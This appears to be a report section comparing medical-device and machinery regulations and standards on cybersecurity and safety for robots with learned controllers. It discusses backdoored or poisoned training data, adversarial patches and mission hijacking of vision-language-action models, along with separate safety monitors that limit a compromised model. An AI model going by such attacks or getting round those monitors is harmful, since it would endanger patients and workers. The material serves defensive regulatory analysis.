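In January 2025 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 81001-2-1, a technical specification for assurance cases about the safety and security of health software, including medical devices. ISO's *Health software and health IT systems safety, effectiveness and security* (2025) requires an organisation that writes such a case to define its top goal, justify that choice, provide an argument, and supply a body of evidence. It adopts the vocabulary of GSN and a six-step method:

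1. State the goal.
2. Define its basis, such as the version of the system and where people will use it.
3. Choose a strategy for showing that the goal is true.
4. Define the basis of that strategy, including its assumptions.
5. Divide the goal into smaller goals, and repeat the steps for each.
6. Identify the evidence that supports the smallest goals.

The specification is meant to help makers and hospitals exchange information. In its assurance case, a maker might claim that a product meets a regulator's requirements and make assumptions about where a hospital will install it. The hospital then builds its own case on the maker's, and ISO expects it to show that those assumptions hold. This division of labour is useful because the maker of a surgical robot cannot inspect every hospital's network.

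Following the specification can also conflict with the FDA's advice. A maker could follow it and assume that the hospital keeps intruders off its network, while the FDA recommends designing for a network that an adversary already controls. A maker who sells in the United States would do better not to rely on the hospital's protection.

The specification is also inconsistent about the meaning of "solution", one of its main terms. In GSN, a solution is a reference to evidence. ISO defines it as a reference to something that "points to a technical implementation", but elsewhere uses the word for evidence. Someone who followed the definition literally might offer the robot's encryption as a solution, when the case needs test results showing that the encryption works. The separate requirement for a body of evidence should prevent this mistake if reviewers enforce it.

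The annexes contain reusable patterns, including one of about twelve pages for AI and a separate one-page pattern for security. An assurance case for a controller that may be compromised needs elements of both. Compliance with the specification is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it.

### European device rules and the AI Act

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires makers to develop software according to the state of the art, taking account of risk management and information security. They must also specify the minimum security measures the software needs to run as intended, including protection against unauthorised access. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent organisation called a notified body normally checks the maker's documentation before the device goes on sale. MDCG 2019-16, European guidance from 2019, explains how security risks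 feed into safety risk management, much as the FDA's guidance does.

The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes AI that is a medical device or a safety component of one, if a notified body has to assess the device. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, makers must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pretrained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. In its original form, the Act let makers include evidence that they met these requirements in their existing device documentation, to avoid two separate assessments.

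European law therefore covers attacks on the model in a binding text, whereas the FDA does so in a draft. But the phrase "where appropriate" is open to interpretation, and the Act does not specify how many poisoned recordings a model must tolerate or how a maker should show that the model contains no backdoor. Technical standards are supposed to supply these details. Delays to those standards were one reason the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the duties for regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028 at the latest.

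### What regulators did about vulnerable devices

Regulators have already had to act on several vulnerable devices. The table gives four cases from FDA safety notices.

| Device and date of notice | Possible effect of an attack | Number affected in the US | Response | Patient harm known at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospira Symbiq infusion pump, July 2015 | Changed dose | Not stated | FDA urged hospitals to stop using it | None |
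| St. Jude Medical (Abbott) pacemakers, August 2017 | Drained battery or wrong pacing | About 465,000 devices | Software update at a clinic | None |
| Medtronic MiniMed insulin pumps, June 2019 | Too much or too little insulin | About 4,000 patients | Recall and replacement | None confirmed |
| Contec CMS8000 patient monitor, January 2025 | Outside control of the monitor; leaked patient data | Not stated | FDA advised users to disconnect it from networks | None |

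The absence of known harm is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. An insulin overdose caused by an attack may look like the patient's mistake, and a device without security logs has no record to show otherwise. Alemzadeh and colleagues raised the same concern about surgical robots, where an attacker could make an attack look like a malfunction. The FDA now recommends that devices record suspicious events and store the logs off the device, which should make later notices more informative.

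The pacemaker case shows that a security update can itself endanger patients. Based on earlier updates, the FDA's notice put the chance of a complete loss of function at 0.003%. At that rate, about 14 devices would have failed if all 465,000 had been updated. The FDA therefore told doctors to discuss the risks and benefits with each patient, and to consider performing the update where emergency pacing was available. Doctors and patients had no such choice with the insulin pumps, because Medtronic could not adequately update them. The FDA's demand for updatable devices is meant to prevent this kind of problem.

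Attacks can also harm patients without interfering with a device's controls. The FDA cites a 2020 ransomware attack that forced a German hospital to send patients elsewhere. One woman died after being diverted, though prosecutors could not establish that the delay had caused her death.

### A surgical robot with a compromised controller

None of those four devices had a learned controller that moved anything, but surgical robots may soon have one. The FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The agency opened a two-day workshop on autonomous and remotely operated medical robots on 2 December 2026.

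The FDA published draft guidance on surgical robots in late September. The draft is 50 pages long and covers all types of robotic systems (Fornell, 2026, *FDA shares draft guidance for cardiovascular surgical robots*). Industry and patient groups have already asked the FDA to limit the draft's cybersecurity requirements and align them with other guidance, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*. The request for alignment is fair, since makers already have one detailed document on cybersecurity and gain nothing from a second that differs slightly. The draft is also one of the FDA's priorities for fiscal 2027.

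Rules for generative AI are at an even earlier stage. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper and asked for comments. It proposes to judge devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce broadly supports this approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). A surgical robot controlled by a vision-language-action model would rank high on both scales. But neither scale measures how easily an attacker could cause the wrong output, so two robots with the same ranking could need very different protection.

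The table applies the US documents to such a robot.

| Question about the controller | What the FDA asks for or suggests | What the maker has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Could an intruder replace the model or change its commands? | Authenticated commands, signed updates, penetration tests | Whether checks on commands come after the last point an intruder could reach |
| Could the training data contain a backdoor? | A threat model that covers the supply chain; the AI draft names data poisoning | How to search, and how much evidence is enough |
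| Could an altered scene mislead the model? | Tests with unexpected inputs; the AI draft names model evasion | Which patches to test, and what failure rate is acceptable |
| Is the retrained model still safe? | A change plan agreed in advance | Whether the plan includes tests for tampering |
| What protects the patient once the model is compromised? | Protection of critical functions in a partly compromised device | Which functions are critical, what monitors them, and what a safe response is |

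The last row matters most for the safety argument, and it is where the maker has the most freedom. Neither section 524B nor the final cybersecurity guidance requires proof that a patient would stay safe whatever the learned controller commanded. A maker could offer such proof by using a separate monitor that limits the instrument's speed and position. This would probably be more persuasive than any number of tests on the model, although a movement within those limits could still cut the wrong tissue.

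Many makers will therefore want to rely on the surgeon to notice a problem and take over. The FDA allows makers to transfer some risks to users, but only if the makers explain the risks and the users can manage them. It suggests that usability tests include the tasks users would perform to manage these risks. For a surgical robot, the maker could test how quickly surgeons recognise a hijacked movement and whether they can stop it before it does damage. In the Raven II tests, however, the altered commands took effect far faster than a person can react.

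The FDA counts delayed or denied care as harm in safety risk management, alongside physical injury. Stopping the robot during an operation can therefore cause harm, so the maker also needs evidence that the surgical team can finish the operation without it.

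## Industrial robot and machinery rules on cybersecurity and safety

Most industrial robots go on sale without review by an agency like the FDA. In the European Union, the maker normally assesses its own machine, declares that it complies with the law and attaches the CE mark. This makes technical standards important, although they are voluntary. The European Commission cites some of them, called harmonised standards, in the EU's Official Journal. If a maker fully applies a harmonised standard, its machine is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

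### How the standards divide the work

The general standards come from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC 61508 covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control systems performing their safety functions correctly. It grades these functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For a function in constant use, SIL 2 allows an average of at most one dangerous failure in a million hours, and SIL 3 allows at most one in ten million hours.

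Engineers calculate these rates from hardware failure data, and use disciplined development methods to keep mistakes out of the design and software. The calculation leaves out attacks because nobody knows their rate. The 2010 edition calls for a security threat analysis if malicious or unauthorised action is reasonably foreseeable, but leaves the methods to security standards.

The main security standards are the IEC 62443 series. Under these standards, engineers divide a plant into zones of equipment with similar security needs and control the connections between the zones. They assign each zone a target security level based on the attacker it should withstand.

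| Security level | What the zone should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse |
| 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple means, few resources and general skills |
| 3 | An attacker with sophisticated means, moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems |
| 4 | An attacker with similar skills, extensive resources and strong motivation |

Security levels resemble safety integrity levels (SILs), but they rank the attackers a system can withstand rather than failure rates, and one cannot be converted into the other. For example, a stop function with a very low failure rate can depend on a network that withstands only casual misuse.

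IEC 62443 assumes that safety engineers have already identified the functions that must keep working, and it prohibits security measures from impairing them. For example, a system must not lock an account that operators need for such a function, even temporarily. This rule would have supported the safety engineers on the ship, who feared that mistyped passwords would lock the crew out in an emergency.

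IEC TR 63069, a 2019 technical report, explains how to combine safety and security engineering. Security specialists first establish a security perimeter, a protected area in which all necessary countermeasures are in place and working. Safety engineers then assess the safety functions inside it, assuming that the countermeasures are effective.

This divides the work clearly, but it comes close to assuming that security is perfect, which BSI lists as a false assumption. It also suits learned controllers badly, because an adversarial patch crosses the perimeter as light entering a camera, and a backdoor may already be in the weights before anyone draws the perimeter.

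IEC TS 63074, a 2023 technical specification, covers threats and vulnerabilities that could stop a machine's safety-related control system from keeping the machine safe. It relies on IEC 62443 for the countermeasures. A learned controller that only chooses movements is usually not part of that control system. In that case, its compromise matters under the specification only if it gives the attacker a way to reach the safety functions.

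### AI in functional safety standards

IEC 61508 is older than today's learned controllers, and its software part recommends against using AI to correct faults in functions above SIL 1. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, gives broader guidance. It distinguishes between AI that performs a safety function, AI that can only affect one indirectly, and AI that is isolated well enough to have no effect on one.

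The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess Class I with existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify the properties the system needs and methods to demonstrate them. They cannot yet do this for Class III.

A vision-language-action model with billions of parameters would probably fall into Class III, so a robot maker has good reason to claim that the model is isolated from the safety functions. The flaw in the chatbot service of Unitree's G1 showed that this claim needs evidence from a security analysis. ISO and IEC have been working on a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that would turn the guidance into requirements.

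### What the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 added

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the finished application or cell. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) replaced the 2011 edition and added cybersecurity "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety". The cybersecurity design requirements take up less than a page, and a second short clause covers what the instruction handbook must contain.

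The standard gives far more space to safety functions, including a mandatory annex. It has separate clauses on monitoring speed limits, monitoring a standstill, limiting stopping time and distance, and setting the parameters of safety functions. An attacker would want to change these values.

The revision also sorts robots into two classes with different functional safety requirements and adds a maximum-force test for Class I robots. The test measures the robot as delivered, so an assurance case that cites it should establish whether an attacker could raise the force by changing software.

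The second part of ISO 10218 now includes most of ISO/TS 15066, the specification behind the welding cell's operating modes. The new edition drops the term "collaborative robot" because ISO holds that only an application can be developed and validated as collaborative. This correction is useful, but it creates a problem for robots that accept spoken instructions, because an operator can change the application without touching the installation, for example by telling the robot to hand over a knife instead of a bracket.

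ISO 10218 covers workplaces where the public is excluded and the operators are working adults. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists examples of robots outside its scope, including surgical, military, undersea and space robots, remotely operated manipulators, prosthetics and consumer service robots. The Raven II, the Vision 60 and the Shark vacuums are therefore outside it, though their makers can still apply its principles.

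In the United States, the robotics trade association A3 adopted both parts as a national standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. The standard is voluntary, and the country has no equivalent of the EU law that requires machines to be protected against corruption before they can be sold.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, formally *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It excludes many household appliances, as well as machines specially designed for military or police use or for temporary research use in laboratories.

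Annex III contains the essential health and safety requirements. Section 1.1.9, on protection against corruption, requires that connecting another device "does not lead to a hazardous situation", whether the device is attached directly or communicates remotely, as quoted in IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. Makers must also identify the software and data that are critical for meeting the safety requirements, protect them adequately against accidental and deliberate corruption, and ensure that the machine collects evidence of interventions.

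A learned controller's weights are critical data in this sense, and need protection, if the maker relies on the model not to release a workpiece in mid-swing. Section 1.3.3 requires precautions against falling or ejected objects, whatever the cause. The maker might argue that the weights are not critical if a separate system stops the arm whenever someone comes near, but that system would not meet this requirement by itself.

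Section 1.2.1, on the safety and reliability of control systems, requires them to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that could lead to a hazardous situation, where appropriate to the circumstances and risks. The wording is broad enough to include an adversarial patch, even though a patch involves no connected device. So many attacks on openly available models have been published that a manufacturer using such a model would find it hard to argue that a patch was unforeseeable.

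Older requirements in Annex III also help. The emergency stop must work in every operating mode, and losing the network connection must not cause the machine to drop what it is holding. Other requirements were clearly written with accidents in mind. For example, protective devices must be adjustable "only by means of an intentional action", which prevents accidental changes but not deliberate tampering. The regulation also allows a maker to replace a lockable mode switch with another method that restricts functions to certain operators. If that method exists only in software, as the mode switch of ABB's YuMi appeared to, the maker must protect it against corruption.

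#### Behaviour that evolves

Section 1.2.1 sets additional requirements for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. These systems must not cause the machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space. They must allow safety-related decisions to be recorded, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times.

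A runtime monitor can enforce the movement space, since it needs only the arm's position and speed. The defined task is harder to enforce. The mission hijacking attacks in *AuthGuard-R* broke no physical limit, but they took the robot beyond its task. The regulation therefore covers some attacks that a safety case about collisions would miss. But for a robot that follows open-ended instructions, the maker first has to define the task narrowly enough that someone can check whether the robot stays within it.

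It is also unclear which controllers count as self-evolving. A model that keeps learning in the factory clearly does, but many robots run a model whose weights stay fixed until the next update. IBF Solutions reports that industry groups complained that the term had no settled interpretation.

The same phrase determines when a notified body must assess the product. The rule covers safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and similar systems embedded in machinery. A learned model that detects people and triggers the stop could fall under it, but one that only moves the arm would not, because moving the arm isn't a safety function.

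This makes sense if the safety functions are independent of the controller, since they then limit the damage the controller can do. But the maker may be the only one who checks that independence before the robot goes on sale.

#### The argument about dates

Industry groups asked the Commission to postpone the cybersecurity requirements to 11 December 2027, when the main duties of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act begin. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) warned of having to go through compliance twice and of standards arriving too late. According to IBF Solutions, the groups put compliance costs at more than €1 million per platform architecture. The European Trade Union Confederation replied that hazards from remote access were not new, and that companies that had done nothing so far would not use extra time either.

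Both sides have a point. The hazard is old, but makers may have to redesign a controller to collect the required evidence of interventions. Those who do so before the standard is final may have to redesign it again.

The European Commission still foresaw no delay to these requirements in April, according to the draft minutes of its *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, which runs to July 2026, lists no postponement of them. A separate proposal in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026) would amend the regulation again, but its changes concern digitalisation and common specifications.

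Certificates issued under the old directive remain valid until they expire. If a product with one of these certificates needs a new examination for cybersecurity or AI, the notified body can issue a supplementary certificate covering only those subjects. The safety and security evidence for one robot may then date from different years, so an assurance case that cites both certificates should confirm that they cover the same version of the robot.

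At the same meeting, France objected to a draft revision of ISO 12100, the general standard for machine risk assessment. The draft would allow alternatives where fixed or interlocked guards are impractical, while the regulation requires physical barriers for some hazards. The members broadly agreed that the draft needed improvement. The type of guard matters when a controller may be compromised, because most alternatives to a fixed fence depend on software.

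### EN 50742, the standard for protection against corruption

CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, is preparing EN 50742 to show manufacturers how to meet the new requirements. According to the catalogue entry for CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), the standard addresses section 1.1.9 and points (a) and (f) of section 1.2.1. Those points concern malicious attempts and the log of interventions and software versions, so the standard does not cover the extra requirements for self-evolving behaviour.

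CENELEC's public draft *Safety of machinery* (2025) holds that vulnerabilities "cannot create new hazards". Bloomfield and colleagues took the same view of their infusion pump in 2013. This view works well for a machine with a fixed cycle, because engineers can list its possible movements. A robot with a general-purpose controller can do many things that nobody planned, so its list of hazards has to cover both its intended tasks and anything else the arm could do under an attacker's control.

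CENELEC also holds that nobody can predict the probability of a malicious attempt, and that engineers can assess the risk only by its impact on functional safety. The draft gives makers two routes:

- Approach A is for machines developed without IEC 62443. The maker assesses the threats and assigns a safety-related security level, from SRSL0 to SRSL3, to each safety function.
- Approach B is for makers who already work with IEC 62443. They use its requirements for secure development, systems and components.

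IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* explains how the levels in Approach A work. The maker rates the machine's exposure, the attacker's capabilities and the time available for an attack, then combines these ratings into an attack potential. SRSL0 is for completely isolated networks, and SRSL3 is for a significant or critical attack potential, which IBF Solutions describes as a highly probable or almost certain attack. That description is hard to reconcile with CENELEC's statement about probability. The levels make more sense as a measure of how easy an attack would be, much like the FDA's exploitability.

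An annex on threat modelling takes up more than half of the draft's 67 pages. Its examples include a packaging machine and a radio-controlled loading crane, both of which engineers can analyse without having to predict what a neural network might do.

The protective measures include authenticated access to settings such as speed limits and a check at start-up that the software carries the maker's signature. If the machine detects corrupted data in its safety control system, it must go into a safe state. These measures would have stopped several of the attacks on Unitree's and ABB's robots. The signature protects the learned model only if the maker signs the weights along with the program.

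Three limits of the draft matter for learned controllers. It covers a machine's interfaces to external services but not the services themselves, so if the model runs on a remote server, only the connection is in scope. It does not address the role of the user, who may fine-tune the model. It also does not apply to machines installed before its publication.

The public enquiry ended on 27 February 2026, and the April minutes give October as the target for publication. IBF Solutions reports that by 5 October the national standards bodies had a final draft, FprEN 50742:2026, for the last vote. Makers will get a presumption of conformity only after the standard is published and the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. The Commission was trying to speed up the citation so that it would come before January 2027.

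### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, which include most robots that connect to a network or another device. Medical devices have their own rules and are exempt. The main duties apply from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* (July 2026). Makers will then have to assess cybersecurity risks, deliver products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and provide security updates throughout a support period.

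Reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives the deadlines. A maker who learns that someone is exploiting a vulnerability must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72. The final report is due at most 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month.

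A robot maker's responsibilities are clear enough for software flaws, but less clear when it learns that a customer's robot froze in front of a printed patch. The patch may exploit a weakness in the model, but the maker may have no fix to deliver, and every robot that uses a similar model may have the same weakness.

The Act also fills part of the gap that EN 50742 leaves for remote models. It treats remote data processing as part of a product if the maker is responsible for the software and the product could not perform one of its functions without that processing. A robot controller that runs on the maker's own server would normally meet both conditions.

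### The AI Act after the July 2026 amendment

Until July 2026, Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which sets duties concerning attacks on learned models, was due to apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved machinery to a different part of the Act's list of product laws. As a result, only a few of the Act's provisions now apply to high-risk AI in machinery, and Article 15 is not one of them.

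Instead of applying the AI Act directly, the European Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the relevant parts of the Act, including Article 15, and apply by 2 August 2028. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation, describes this change as a late addition that long remained contentious. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that makers should in principle not need two separate conformity assessments, but that this depends on what the Commission writes.

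| Rule | Applies from | Changed in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | 11 September 2026 | No |
| Machinery Regulation, including sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 | 20 January 2027 | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | 11 December 2027 | No |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Yes, from August 2027 |
| AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 | Yes, new |

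For more than 18 months after the Machinery Regulation takes effect, makers may have no binding rules that explicitly mention data poisoning or adversarial inputs, though the general requirement to withstand foreseeable malicious attempts still applies. Once harmonised standards for the AI Act exist, makers can also use them temporarily to show that high-risk AI meets the Machinery Regulation.

The new requirements may not apply to many learned controllers, because they cover only high-risk AI. An AI system is high-risk under this part of the Act only if it is a safety component or is itself a product covered by the listed law, and the product also needs a third-party assessment. The amended definition of a safety component covers components whose failure or malfunction endangers people, so a controller that can swing a heavy arm into somebody would seem to qualify. But an ordinary robot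 arm does not need a third-party assessment, so its controller would probably not be high-risk, even if the arm's movements are very dangerous.

The amendment treats high-risk AI that meets certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act as complying with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. This rule is not among the provisions that still apply to machines, so a robot maker cannot rely on it unless the Commission includes an equivalent in the new requirements.

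### One robot arm under all these documents

Suppose a company sells a robot arm for factories in the EU. The arm runs a pretrained vision-language-action model that the company bought from a supplier and fine-tuned. A laser scanner and a separate safety controller stop the arm when a person comes close. The table shows how each document addresses an attacker who compromises the model, and how much of the company's answer has to be an argument.

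| Document | Does it address the compromise? | Checklist or argument |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Only through an analysis of foreseeable threats | Argument that safety functions reach their SIL |
| IEC 62443 | Yes, for attacks through software and networks | Argument for the target level, then a list of requirements |
| ISO 10218 | Where it affects the safety of the robot | Mostly requirements to verify, based on a risk assessment |
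| Machinery Regulation | Yes, in general terms | Argument about what is foreseeable and adequate |
| EN 50742 (final draft) | Yes, for corrupted software, data and interfaces | Argument for the threat assessment, then a list of requirements |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, as a weakness in a digital product | Risk assessment, then a list of requirements |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Names the attacks, but does not apply directly to machines | Argument about which measures are appropriate |

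None of these documents requires the maker to write an assurance case. But they use terms such as "adequately" and "reasonably foreseeable", which the maker can't apply without giving reasons, and an assurance case is a good place to keep those reasons together.

The rules overlap most on intrusions over a network. The Machinery Regulation, EN 50742, IEC 62443 and the Cyber Resilience Act all call for controlled access and protected software, so one set of penetration tests and signature checks could support all four. The maker still has to assess the results separately under the Machinery Regulation and the Cyber Resilience Act, because a flaw that exposes only customer data matters only under the second. A flaw that lets somebody shorten the stopping distance in the settings matters under both.

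The rules cover attacks through the model itself much less thoroughly. Section 1.2.1 gives the maker a general duty that applies to printed patches, but no standard specifies which patches to test. For poisoned training data, a maker can point to signed weights and access controls, but these show only that nobody changed the model after it was signed. In both cases the best protection is the separate safety controller, which covers collisions but not objects the arm throws.

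The new machinery requirements also need not cover the duties of the pretrained model's supplier. Article 25 of the AI Act requires suppliers of components for high-risk AI to agree in writing with the maker on the information and technical access they will provide. The amendment lists the parts of the Act that the machinery requirements must reflect, but Article 25 is not on the list. The robot maker may therefore need a contract that gives it the right to ask who collected the training data.

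A factory that buys a robot arm may fine-tune its model again. Under the Machinery Regulation, whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties. A digital change counts as substantial only if the original manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. A fine-tuned model that grips less reliably could increase the risk of dropped parts without requiring any of these measures. The factory would then be running a controller that the manufacturer never assessed, and this rule would not require the factory to repeat the assessment, although it would still have general duties to its workers.
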